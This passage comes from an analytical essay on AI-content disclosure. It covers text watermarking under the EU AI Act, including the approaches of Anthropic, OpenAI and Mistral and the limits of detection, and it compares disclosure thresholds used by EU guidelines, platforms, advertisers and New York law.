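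So even just above the threshold, the detector misses one passage in five. The exemption also covers much of what people read online, including most comments and product reviews. A doctor's short AI-drafted reply to a patient could be exempt too.

### How companies came to mark text

In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI, proposed the approach behind the newer watermarks. Google has used its version, SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024. OpenAI also developed a method but didn't deploy it at the time. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* mentions possible effects on non-English writers as one concern.

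Companies also had a commercial reason to wait. *Position* (2025), a paper on incentives, points out that watermarking text to prevent misuse brings the provider little direct benefit and can push users towards models that don't use a watermark. A legal duty on every provider in the EU market weakens that reason, because customers there can't switch as easily to a competitor that doesn't watermark its text.

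According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The total overstates support for watermarking, because the code has separate sections for marking and for visible labels. A later version of the list shows 95 signatories for the marking section and 192 for the labelling section, with some organisations in both. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek appears in the marking section, though the law also applies to companies that haven't signed.

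In August, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark text worldwide, because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. It has since added watermarks to older models. In October, OpenAI chose a narrower rollout. Its watermark, textGrain, applies by default only to eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, but businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn it on anywhere. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

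Mistral published its own watermarking method on 2 December, the day the transition period for older systems ended. Mistral reports finding the mark in 91 to 95% of 256-token responses, with a target of one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked texts. The method beat comparable versions of Google's and OpenAI's watermarks in Mistral's tests, but all these results need outside confirmation because Mistral was testing its own product.

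Most people still can't check a text themselves. The code lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts until the technology improves, because unreliable results could mislead the public. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company's detector is open to eligible groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", meaning that a company can meet its legal duty while the person reading the text learns nothing.

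### What a detected mark shows

Anthropic says its key can show only how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. A positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries a full watermark even if a person spent months on the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. The watermark doesn't identify the user or determine who owns the text.

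A negative result is even weaker evidence. The passage may be too short, an unmarked model may have written it, or someone may have edited it heavily afterwards. It may also come from another company's model. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's detector is similarly limited. Li Xiang, the first author of the company's technical paper on textGrain, told *China Science Daily* that a watermark is a clue for tracing a text and can't show how much of it a person or a model wrote.

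### The proofread email and the reviewed article

EU law exempts standard editing, such as grammar correction, from the marking duty, but Anthropic watermarks everything Claude writes. Meanwhile, a publisher can print an AI-written article without a visible label if an editor has reviewed it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out the odd result that a proofread email gets a label while an AI-written article may not need one. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* raises a similar concern about press releases that people draft and Claude only tidies or translates.

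The comparison overstates what happens to the email. The watermarking software runs while Claude corrects the grammar, but a detector would probably find no watermark, so translation is a better example.

| Text | Would a detector probably find a mark? | Does EU law require a visible label? |
|---|---|---|
| Email that a person wrote and AI proofread | No | No |
| Private letter that a person wrote and AI translated | Yes, if it is long enough | No |
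| News article that AI wrote and an editor reviewed | Yes, if it is long enough and the editor changed little | No, if the publisher takes editorial responsibility |

So a detector could give the same result for the letter and the article, even though a person supplied all the ideas in the letter and perhaps none in the article. Readers of all three texts see no notice.

Anthropic may still have understood the law correctly. The software adds the mark as the model generates the text, before anyone knows whether an editor will review it. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, defends the company's approach as a good-faith effort to comply, and notes that Google did something very similar years earlier without the same backlash. But the mark shows only that a model chose words, and most people who ask about AI use want to know more.

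### Whether perfect detection would measure contribution

The ethicists Brian Earp, Julian Savulescu, Udo Schüklenk and Sebastian Porsdam Mann argue that better technology wouldn't solve this problem. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, 2026) previews their argument, which concerns academic publishing. They think many efforts to detect AI text are motivated by a wish to know how much a person contributed intellectually. Even a flawless watermark shows only whether a model influenced the wording, which may be a poor guide to that contribution. So an editor with perfect detection might still not know how much of the intellectual work a person did.

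Their claim about what a watermark shows is the safest part of the argument, since Anthropic says much the same. A chemist might run an experiment for two years and have Claude write up the results, and the paper would carry a strong watermark. Another might get both the hypothesis and the analysis from a chatbot but write every sentence by hand, and that paper would carry no watermark. The code does allow detectors to report what proportion of a text AI generated, but that would measure only AI's share of the wording, not its share of the research.

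Whether wording is a poor guide to contribution depends on who is using AI and for what. When only careless authors paste in AI text, a watermark is a useful warning. Russell and colleagues, for example, found far more false claims in newspaper articles that a detector classed as fully AI-written than in those it classed as human. The study measured accuracy, not contribution, but an editor could reasonably check the first group more closely.

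The warning stops being useful once careful authors also use AI for their prose. Of the 159 ICLR statements that Leysen and colleagues sorted, 24 described AI doing research work largely on its own. If all 159 papers also contained AI-polished prose, a perfect detector would flag every one, and a flagged paper would have a 15% chance of being among the 24, the same as before the test. Earp and colleagues' claim therefore becomes more plausible as AI editing spreads.

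Evidence that a model chose the words reveals more about a person's contribution when the wording is a large part of the work. A novelist's sentences are much of what readers pay for, and some students work out what they think by drafting. But a teacher would still need to know whether the model had drafted the essay or translated it.

Earp and colleagues start from the premise that people mainly want to know about intellectual contribution, which is the easiest part of their argument to dispute. Journal editors who forbid peer reviewers to use AI want to know whether a reviewer put a confidential manuscript into a chatbot, and a watermark in the review is direct evidence of that. Earp and colleagues accept that imperfect evidence may help investigators examine breaches of such rules. The EU's code lists misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception among the risks it addresses,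 but not undeserved academic credit. In *On AI Text Watermarking*, Erz (2026) complains that many critics misunderstand either what watermarks do or what the law is for.

Others question whether contribution is the right measure. Denmark's culture minister said that the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg, who had used AI while writing an autobiography, had not written the book himself. Bjerre (2026) replies in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* that an author is the person who can answer for a text, however much help that person had. In *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, Weinberg (2026) describes a different test, proposed by the philosopher Kyle van Oosterum, under which a writer may ask AI to do whatever it would be acceptable to ask a person to do. That permits fact-checking and suggested cuts but not unacknowledged ghostwriting. A watermark can't settle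 either test, because it doesn't show whether the writer understands the text or whether Claude ghostwrote or copyedited it.

### Evidence to weigh, and the risk of false accusation

Defenders of watermarks can accept nearly all of this and reply that a mark was only meant as evidence. Other evidence of how a text was produced has the same limits. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, observes that an article's having gone through peer review doesn't show that its claims are valid or that the reviewers were thorough. Editors still find it useful to know that an article was reviewed. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggests that a mark could help a business check a supplier's work or help a creator explain how a piece was made.

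A detected watermark is stronger evidence of AI use when AI text is common among the texts tested. Suppose a conference tests 1,000 abstracts of 200 tokens each, with a detector that finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 abstracts are marked, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 9, so a flag is right 90% of the time. If only 10 are marked, it correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags about 10, so more than half of the flags are wrong. With Mistral's target of one false alarm per 1,000, the detector would wrongly flag only about one abstract in either case.

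But misreading correct flags may be a greater danger to honest authors than statistical error. Suppose 50 of the 80 correct flags are on abstracts that researchers wrote in their own language and had Claude translate, as the conference allows. Organisers who treated every flag as proof of ghostwriting would wrongly accuse those 50 people as well as the 9 flagged by mistake. Better detection would make this worse, because it would find more of the translations.

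Text watermarks may be unfair to people who write in a second language, but for a different reason than older AI detectors. Earp and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues in which seven older detectors often misclassified essays by non-native English speakers as AI text. Those detectors relied on style, whereas a watermark test compares the words with a secret key, so plain or formulaic English shouldn't by itself look marked. But people who write in a second language have more reason to use AI for translation and heavy editing, which do leave marks. As CEPA, a think tank, points out, a mark may show only that the writer needed help with English. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes users' fear that others will assume AI did all the work, and Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment suggests that many people would.

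An accused author also has trouble contesting the result. ArentFox Schiff notes that only the company with the key can run the test, and nobody can confirm the answer independently. Researchers have also made text look watermarked when it wasn't, and a study for the European Commission (2026) counts resistance to forgery as part of a watermark's reliability. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, conclude that such evidence isn't ready for forensic use. A fair investigation would therefore treat a watermark as a reason to ask the author for drafts and an explanation of the work, and wouldn't punish anyone on the watermark alone. *Why "100% AI-Generated" Is a Verdict, Not a Fact* similarly recommends that institutions look for an accountable intellectual contribution instead of asking who produced each word.

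Restricting detectors to experts reduces the risk of careless accusations, but this protection may not last. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a November preprint in which leading AI models could often identify from a single text, without any key, whether a person or an AI wrote it and which company's AI it was. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, also named the reviewer of 56% of private peer reviews. Anyone with a chatbot can ask for such a guess, but unlike a good watermark test, it doesn't come with a calculated chance that the match is a coincidence.

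## Thresholds based on how much AI changed

Even if readers could find out exactly what AI did to a text or picture, which no watermark can show, someone would still have to decide how much AI involvement is worth mentioning. The most intuitive rule is to require disclosure only when AI contributed enough. This would exempt a job applicant whose word processor corrected the spelling, and it seems fair because people who relied more heavily on AI would have to say so. But there are several ways to measure "enough", and they often give different results.

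### What "enough" could measure

The share of words or pixels that AI produced is the easiest measure to calculate, but it ignores anything AI removed. If a model cuts a 1,000-word article to 500 words without adding any words, it has written 0% of the result, even though it may have deleted every objection to the author's argument.

Disclosure could instead depend on how much AI changed the meaning, at what stage of the work the person used it, or whether they could have done the work without it.

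| Use of AI | Share of words or pixels | Change of meaning | Stage | Could the person have done without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter | All | Little, if the translation is good | Last | No, if they don't know the language |
| Adding "not" to a 1,000-word safety notice | 0.1% | Very large | Last | Yes |
| Plotting a novel that a person then writes | None | Large | First | Perhaps |
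| Sharpening a photograph | Nearly all | Usually none | Last | Yes, by accepting a softer picture |

Researchers have tried to combine such measures. Fang and colleagues describe a scheme by Wan and colleagues that separates writers who plan a text for AI to write from writers who carry out AI's plan. A word count would rate the first group's texts as nearly 100% AI and the second group's as 0%, though many readers would say the second group gave AI the more important job.

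### Where EU law draws the line

The EU AI Act requires machine-readable marks but exempts AI systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user gave them. This exemption doesn't cover visible labels.

The European Commission's guidelines describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example by correcting grammar or improving readability, without generating anything new. An edit no longer counts as standard if it materially changes the content's meaning, style or intent. There is no minimum share of AI-generated content, so a mostly human work can still need a mark.

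| Content | Exempt | Needs a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, translation | Summaries, rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Pictures | Sharpening, minor cropping, removing red-eye or dust spots | Inserting, replacing or removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| Sound and video | Noise reduction, limited stabilisation, transcribing a conversation | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice, realistic video of events that never happened |

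Most of these examples are sensible, but several of the exempt edits add or remove more than the word "editing" suggests. Colourising a black-and-white photograph is exempt, though the model adds colours that the original doesn't record. Filling in pixels to make a picture fit a new shape is also exempt, though it can add scenery that wasn't in the original. The creator LeeYouk interviewed, who extended pictures to fit a magazine layout, probably wouldn't have had to mark them.

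Deleting a visible background is exempt too, but removing people in a way that changes the meaning is not. If a politician's campaign deletes the background of a rally photograph that showed an almost empty hall, the edit arguably fits both descriptions.

Purpose can also matter more than technique, so the same software may require a mark in one use but not in another. A synthetic voice that lets a disabled person speak is exempt because it conveys that person's own meaning, while realistic speech in a specific person's voice normally needs a mark.

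When a tool can make both minor and substantial changes, the exemption covers only the minor ones, so the company has to judge each edit. The European Commission accepts that this requires case-by-case assessment. Software can detect that it removed a litter bin from a photograph, but it can't easily determine whether the picture is for a wedding album or a report on street cleaning. Anthropic avoids making such judgements millions of times a day by watermarking everything Claude writes.

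Small edits also add up. Suppose a writer asks a model to polish an essay 20 times, and each time it changes a random 5% of the words. After the last round, it will have changed about 64% of the original words (1 − 0.95²⁰). If each edit were measured separately, the writer would never reach a threshold above 5%, even though the essay has been largely rewritten.

### The sorting that the EU dropped

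Visible labels in the EU come under a different part of Article 50. The first draft of the voluntary code, Bechmann, De Gregorio and Botan's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), would have had signatories report the degree of AI involvement by sorting content that needed a label into two categories. "Fully AI-generated" meant that the system had made it without any authentic human-authored content, for example from a prompt. "AI-assisted" meant that people and AI had both contributed and AI had affected something important, such as the meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone.

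The draft's examples of AI-assisted content included removing objects, replacing faces, rewriting human text, and applying beauty filters that change someone's apparent age. Some examples looked trivial, but removing background noise counted if it made an interviewee seem to be somewhere else, and adjusting colours counted if it changed the meaning, as a change of skin tone might. The draft therefore classified edits mainly by the effect of the AI, not the size of the edit, so knowing which tool had made an edit was not enough to classify it.

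The second draft dropped the sorting into two categories. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) describes the change as part of a more flexible approach meant to simplify the code and reduce the burden on signatories. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, wrote that they had made any measures beyond the Act's obligations voluntary. They didn't name the two categories, but the explanation fits, because the Act requires deployers to disclose that content "has been artificially generated or manipulated", and one sentence covering both possibilities satisfies that.

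### Three icons and how people understood them

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) compares the drafts and shows that a similar distinction came back in the final code's free icons. One reads "AI generated", another "AI modified", and a third just "AI". Signatories only have to include the letters "AI", though the code encourages them to add whether AI generated or modified the content, and what it changed.

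The extra words were kept because they helped people. In an annex to the code, the European Commission reports user tests in several member states on whether people noticed, understood and trusted the icons. People noticed all the designs easily, but those with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Respondents said explicit wording made the nature of the content less ambiguous.

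The annex gives no sample sizes or scores, so we can't tell how much clearer the wording was. It also doesn't report whether publishers given the same picture would choose the same icon, which matters just as much. If one newspaper labels a picture "modified" and another would label it "generated", readers will understand the words and still be misinformed.

News summaries show how easily this could happen. The first draft gave AI summaries of human-written text as an example of AI-assisted content. PayTechLaw's *AI Act*, a legal guide to the icons, gives AI-generated news summaries as an example for the "AI generated" icon. Both choices are defensible, since AI wrote the summary but a person wrote the article it summarises.

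Other content, such as an AI-made picture that an artist has half repainted, fits neither icon. The guide reserves "AI generated" for works with no human-created elements apart from the prompt, and "AI modified" for human-made content that AI later changed. The plain "AI" icon would be accurate, but it would give viewers the least information. The code leaves the problem to a voluntary task force, which is to look for common ways to disclose the type of AI involvement.

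### Meta's label for lightly edited photographs

Meta's "Made with AI" label didn't distinguish degrees of AI involvement, so in 2024 it appeared on photographs that had only been retouched. Silicon Republic reported that retouching tools had added industry-standard indicators to the files, which Meta's apps turned into labels. In effect, the threshold was whether someone had used a tool that recorded AI use, however little the tool had changed. This surprised many creators, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, an introduction to Meta's case study.

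Meta's new wording, "AI info", was accurate only because Meta was no longer claiming that AI had made the picture. In September 2024, Meta made its second change within three months, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). Pictures that Meta detected as AI-generated kept the label on the post, but for pictures only edited with AI, Meta moved the label to the post's menu.

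This spared photographers an embarrassing label, but it grouped edits that viewers would see very differently. Data Phoenix's *Meta is relocating the AI info label in AI-edited or modified images* contrasts widening a real photograph with adding people who weren't there. The new rule put the disclosure for both in a menu that few viewers would open. A completely AI-made picture of a fruit bowl would have had a more prominent label than a real street scene with an added crowd.

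For advertisements, Meta has used a threshold of "significant" editing with its own AI tools, and gives generating a new background as an example. This threshold is a better guide to what viewers might care about, but "significant", like "enough", leaves unclear how much editing counts.

### Steam's rule for what players encounter

In January 2026, Valve, the company that runs Steam, revised its disclosure form to ask developers about AI only in marketing material and in content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. PCGamesN reported that Valve noted many development tools now have AI built in and said "efficiency gains" from them are not the focus. Developers must still disclose AI-made artwork, sound, story or localisation, and must state separately whether the game uses AI to generate content while people play.

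This threshold is based on the stage of the work. It addresses much of Tim Sweeney's objection that AI will soon be involved in nearly all production, because it exempts a studio that used a chatbot for its spreadsheets. It is also easier to apply than a percentage, since a developer usually knows which files are in the finished game.

The line is less clear for computer code. Code also ships with the game, where it controls how enemies behave and affects how often the game crashes. Yet Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* lists code helpers among the tools that need no disclosure. Game Industry Library's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games* reports that 56% of about 3,800 committed Steam fans surveyed in summer 2026 thought developers should disclose AI coding tools. Committed fans may have stronger views than most players, and the figure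 doesn't show how many would use the information.

Steam requires a studio to disclose that it used AI to translate its menus into Polish, for example, because Polish players will read the result. Under the EU's guidelines, by contrast, a faithful translation doesn't even need a machine-readable mark.

### Copy-editing and copyright

Academic publishers have set different thresholds for declaring AI edits to prose. Springer Nature doesn't require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing", which it defines as improving the readability and style of human-written text and correcting errors of grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. Elsevier's exemption has been narrower, covering basic tools that check grammar, spelling and references. An author who has a chatbot smooth every sentence of a paper could therefore have to declare it to Elsevier but not to Springer Nature.

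Such exemptions probably explain part of the gap He and Bu found between estimated and disclosed AI use, since an author who used AI only to polish the prose may not have had to disclose it.

The US Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance requires people who register a work to disclose AI-generated material in it and to exclude from their claim any that is "more than de minimis", meaning more than trivial. The Office has explained this threshold as whether the material would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. A corrected comma wouldn't qualify, but a single AI-written poem in a 400-page novel would, even though it is far less than 1% of the text.

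This test works reasonably well because its only purpose is to establish which parts of a work the law protects. In February 2023 the Office limited its registration of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* to the author's text and the selection and arrangement of the material. It excluded the individual images, which came from the image generator Midjourney. A reader choosing a comic might also want to know which parts came from the author. But a reader who wants to know whether a factual article is reliable would learn little from a test of creativity.

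### Which kinds of involvement people want disclosed

All these thresholds come from companies and officials. In August 2025, Fang and colleagues ran an experiment with 727 Americans to find out when readers and writers think AI use should be disclosed. Each person imagined being either the reader or the writer of an AI-assisted text, such as a cover letter, a tutorial or a story. The descriptions differed in four features of the AI use, and each person answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary.

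The table shows how each feature changes the odds of a "yes". If half of readers would otherwise want disclosure, multiplying the odds by 2.6 raises the share to 72%, and multiplying them by 0.29 lowers it to 22%. The figures for writers combine the researchers' estimates for readers with the estimated differences between readers and writers.

| Feature of the AI use | Effect on readers' odds | Effect on writers' odds |
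|---|---|---|
| The writer used the AI's text with little editing | × 2.6 | × 2.3 |
| The writer could have done similar work without AI | × 0.47 | × 0.73 |
| The writer steered the AI towards a clear goal | × 0.29 | × 1.4 |
| The writer put in a lot of effort | × 0.95 | × 0.79 |

Effort made no significant difference to whether people wanted disclosure, which surprised the researchers. Neither did the purpose of the text, as people were about as likely to want disclosure for a story as for a cover letter. Readers and writers differed significantly on only one of the four features, whether the writer had let AI take the lead. Readers wanted disclosure much more when the writer had done so, whereas writers, if anything, thought it less necessary.

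This disagreement seems to explain most of the gap between readers and writers. When all four features were low, writers had about 80% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary. When the writer had steered the AI and the other three features stayed low, writers' odds were only about 5% lower. A rule that lets writers decide what counts as enough AI use to disclose would therefore tend to fail in the cases readers care about most.

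The participants responded to imagined situations, and each description stated whether the writer could have managed without AI. Real readers would have to take the writer's word for that. A rule based on this ability would also be unfair, because a fluent writer and a struggling one could accept identical corrections from a chatbot, and only the struggling one would have to disclose them.

Fang and colleagues suggest describing AI use by all four features instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They did this in their own paper, reporting "high replaceability, high effortfulness, high intentionality, and low directness". Most readers would probably learn more from the next sentences, where they say they used Grammarly to check grammar and occasionally used ChatGPT to make sentences more fluent.

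### Showing the human and AI shares

A publisher could avoid setting a threshold by showing who did what and letting readers judge. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, collected 69 designs from ten designers and built four of them: a short text, a row of person and robot icons showing the division of work, a display marking AI's part in each of five stages of producing an article, and a chatbot with a menu of questions.

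They tested these displays on 32 people, using two news articles with two versions of each. In the mostly human version, a journalist wrote the article, and ChatGPT wrote the headline and made small style changes. In the mostly AI version, ChatGPT wrote the article from the headline alone. Any of the displays usually let people tell which version they had read, though they found the short text the least effective and the chatbot the most detailed.

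But the design also changed how large AI's part seemed. For the mostly human articles, the row of icons multiplied the odds of people seeing more AI involvement by between 3.5 and 5, compared with the other designs, possibly because a robot icon takes up as much room as a person icon even if AI only wrote a headline. For the mostly AI articles, the display of five stages made people see more human involvement than the text or the chatbot did, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

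A newspaper could therefore choose a diagram that makes its journalists seem to have done more of the work, without stating anything false. A percentage would look more objective, but the newspaper would have to decide what it was a percentage of. The researchers knew what ChatGPT had done because they had written the prompts. An editor would have to rely on a reporter's memory or on software that had recorded each step.

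### The rule applied to the five cases

| Case | AI's share of the result | Change of meaning | Within the EU's editing exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checked cover letter | A few letters | None | Yes |
| Sharpened photograph of a damp wall | Nearly every pixel | Usually none | Yes |
| AI summary that an editor checked | Most of the words | Some, because AI chose what to leave out | No |
| Cloned voice of a candidate | The whole recording | Complete, because the candidate never said it | No |
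| AI-drafted reply that a doctor approved | Most of the words | No earlier text to compare it with | No |

A threshold based on the share of words AI changed gives the result most people would want for the cover letter. The exception is an applicant for a proofreading job who can't spell. The threshold wouldn't require that applicant to disclose using AI, but the employer would want to know whether the applicant could have corrected the letter without it.

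Counting changed pixels would be absurd for the photo of the damp wall, because it would put a label on nearly every photo from a current phone. The EU's exemption for sharpening is much better, but it applies only if the sharpening doesn't change what the picture shows. If sharpening makes a faint stain look like a serious leak, the landlord can reasonably complain, even though the phone's maker would class the edit as routine.

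A threshold based on share of words gives its oddest result for the news summary, where it can require a label only on the version someone checked. Suppose one editor checks every sentence against the original report, finds no errors and changes nothing, while another rewords 60% of the summary without opening the report. The first editor's text is 100% AI and the second's is 40% AI, so a 50% threshold would require a label only on the first.

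The rule requires a label on the cloned voice only because the forger faked the entire recording. Three cloned seconds in an hour of genuine speech would be less than 0.1% of the total, but could be enough to add a confession. A threshold based on share that is low enough to cover those three seconds would also cover many harmless edits. Measuring how much the meaning changed avoids this problem, but requires someone to judge what listeners would take the recording to mean.

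With the doctor's reply, the rule depends on who typed the words. A doctor who approves a model's draft sends a message that is almost entirely AI-written, even if the doctor would have given the same advice without it. A colleague who asks the model what is causing the side effect, believes the answer and types the reply sends a message with no AI-written words. The colleague's patient probably has more reason to want to know that AI was used.

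## Thresholds based on whether people would be misled

A different rule requires disclosure when people would otherwise form a false belief that matters to them, regardless of how much AI did. Under this rule, three seconds of cloned speech need a label if they add a confession the speaker never made, but a photograph that AI has sharpened throughout doesn't need one if it still shows the scene as it was.

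The best argument for this rule is that it still works when nearly everything involves AI. It requires labels only on misleading content, so honest posts don't need them even as more of those posts involve AI. The rule also doesn't need rewriting whenever a camera or word processor gains a new AI function.

British advertising regulation already uses this kind of threshold. *RPC's CAP issues guidance on use of AI in ads*, a law firm's summary, says that the UK has no AI-specific advertising rules. The committee that writes the UK's advertising codes tells advertisers to ask whether the audience is likely to be misled without a disclosure, and then whether a disclosure would clarify the message. The second question matters because a label can't fix every misleading advertisement. If an AI picture shows a cream removing wrinkles that it doesn't remove, the advertiser needs a different picture.

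### The EU's test for deep fakes

The AI Act's definition of a deep fake is the most detailed legal version of this rule. The European Commission divides it into four conditions, all of which AI-made or AI-altered content must meet:

1. It closely resembles its subject, though it needn't be identical.
2. The subject exists. The guidelines stretch this to anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented woman counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't.
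3. The subject is a person, object, place, event or "entity", which here means an animal or other living thing.
4. The content would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

Almost any realistic picture meets the first three conditions, so most disputes will be about the fourth. "Authentic" refers to where content came from and how it was made, and "truthful" to whether what it shows is correct. Content that fails either test can be a deep fake. One of the guidelines' examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. Even if every figure were right and the executive had approved the script, the video would need a label because the executive never recorded it. So the EU's test depends partly on how content was made, even when its message is true.

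The duty to label applies even if the maker doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A company that expects its staff to enjoy the avatar must still label it. This makes sense because the employees' belief is the same whatever the company intended, and a regulator doesn't have to prove intent.

What people expect in a given setting matters. Cinema audiences know that scenery is often fake, so an AI-generated prairie behind real actors doesn't make a film a deep fake, but an AI-generated actor does. If the work is evidently artistic or satirical, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil it.

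The European Commission exempts advertisements that show a real car against an AI-generated background, but requires a label on an AI-generated product image that makes the product look better than it is. The background matters less to buyers than the car, but it can still affect what they believe about the car. If it shows a steep mountain track, viewers may conclude that the car can climb it. The exemption does not apply to advertisements that are likely to mislead people about the product's characteristics or use, but the advertiser has to notice that the background could do so.

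*What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) argues that ordinary image processing is hard to separate from deep fake manipulation. The guidelines address this by focusing on an edit's effect, so replacing a background may be harmless in a shampoo advertisement but misleading in a news photograph.

### When a chatbot is obviously a machine

A provider doesn't have to tell people that its chatbot is AI if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The provider must first work out who is likely to use the system, including people it wasn't made for, and then consider what an average member of that audience would notice. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies for the exception. So does a character in a single-player game, if it is clear to everyone that no other person can take part. A helpdesk chatbot doesn't qualify, and neither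 does a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

The European Commission wants providers to use the exception only when there is "almost no doubt" that people are dealing with a machine. A provider can't rely on it for a system open to the public if this is less obvious to children or others who may be easier to mislead.

As people come to expect machines, providers may argue that more chatbots are obviously AI. According to the guidelines, however, knowing that AI systems exist is not the same as recognising one. Suppose every customer knows that machines handle 80% of a bank's online chats. A customer with no other clues still has a one-in-five chance of talking to a person. By the formula used earlier for labels, an accurate notice would provide 0.72 bits of information. If machines handled 99% of chats, it would provide only 0.08 bits, and the bank would have a much better case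 for leaving it out.

But the duty to give notice also affects what people expect. If chatbots normally carry a notice, a customer who sees none can reasonably conclude that a person is replying. A bank that dropped its notice because it assumed everyone expects a bot would mislead the customers who had learned to rely on notices. The exception should therefore stay narrow as long as most providers follow the rule.

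A court may reject the guidelines' narrow reading, though. The Act refers to a reasonably well-informed person, while the guidelines give great weight to people who are less well informed. Because the guidelines aren't binding, the EU's Court of Justice could give providers more leeway, especially once most adults have used chatbots for years.

### The advertising industry's rule

In January 2026 the IAB (2026) published a voluntary framework for AI in advertisements. It calls for a label when AI use is "material", meaning it could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or human-created. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reviewers using the second version, from August, ask whether the advertisement could deceive people about what they are seeing, whether AI affects claims that influence purchases, and whether the content goes beyond what consumers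 would expect from normal production.

The trade body's members, which include brands, agencies and advertising technology companies, gain from having few labels and from writing the rules themselves. MediaPost's *IAB's AI Disclosure Rules Seek To Calm Regulators, Consumers* notes that one aim was to keep the industry in charge before regulators imposed stricter rules.

The IAB's framework also cites research from NYU Stern, a business school, in which disclosing generative AI cut an advertisement's click-through rate by 31.5%. The IAB uses this figure to argue against labelling everything, but it doesn't show why fewer people clicked. If they would otherwise have mistaken a synthetic person for a satisfied customer, the drop in clicks shows that the label worked.

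Some of the framework's examples don't fit its own test. A furniture shop that generates pictures of its products from a prompt must label them, even if they are accurate in every detail. This rule depends on how the pictures were made, which is easier to judge than what shoppers believe. But a hotel can use AI to remove tourists from footage of its property without adding a label, because the framework regards this as standard post-production. The footage would mislead someone looking for a quiet hotel.

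The framework also exempts a celebrity's authorised AI double in an ordinary endorsement, on the grounds that viewers know endorsements are paid for. *IAB's New AI Regulations Give Advertisers A Starting Point*, from AdExchanger, gives the example of a clothing brand that uses Taylor Swift's likeness with permission. The ad would need no label if the double said she loves the clothes, but would need one if it falsely said she had worn them at her last concert. Viewers may well know that Swift was paid and still wrongly believe she was filmed. EU law has no such exemption, and under the framework advertisers there should follow the stricter rule.

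### New York's and YouTube's rules

New York's law on "synthetic performers" has applied since 9 June 2026. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digitally created figure meant to look like a human performer, but not like any identifiable one. Advertisers who know that an advertisement of theirs contains such a figure must disclose it conspicuously. Those who don't must pay $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements and advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words.

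The duty applies whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone, as Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out. This makes the law easier to follow, since an advertiser usually knows whether it hired an actor. Applying the duty this broadly also suits the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which championed the bill. LaborPress's *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA NY Office* lists limiting the replacement of performers among the law's benefits, alongside preventing deception. If the label discourages advertisers from using synthetic actors, the union's members benefit even when the advertisement would not have misled anyone.

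YouTube's rule is closer to a test of deception. Under *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators must disclose AI use that generates or meaningfully alters photorealistic content, such as an AI-generated surfer in a promotional video for Maui. They needn't disclose edits that are mainly aesthetic and couldn't mislead viewers about what happened, such as an AI backdrop that makes a parked car seem to move. AI-generated music also needs a label when it is the main focus of a video, even though a song may contain no claim about any event.

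YouTube sells advertising around these videos and offers its own AI tools for making them, so it gains if viewers trust what they watch and creators keep using AI. It promises in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that a label alone won't affect how a video is recommended or whether it can earn money. That removes one reason for creators to hide AI use, but viewers may still avoid labelled videos.

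The same advertisement can get different results under the EU, industry and New York rules:

| Advertisement | EU | IAB | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented, realistic woman recommends a wrinkle cream on video | Label | Label | Label |
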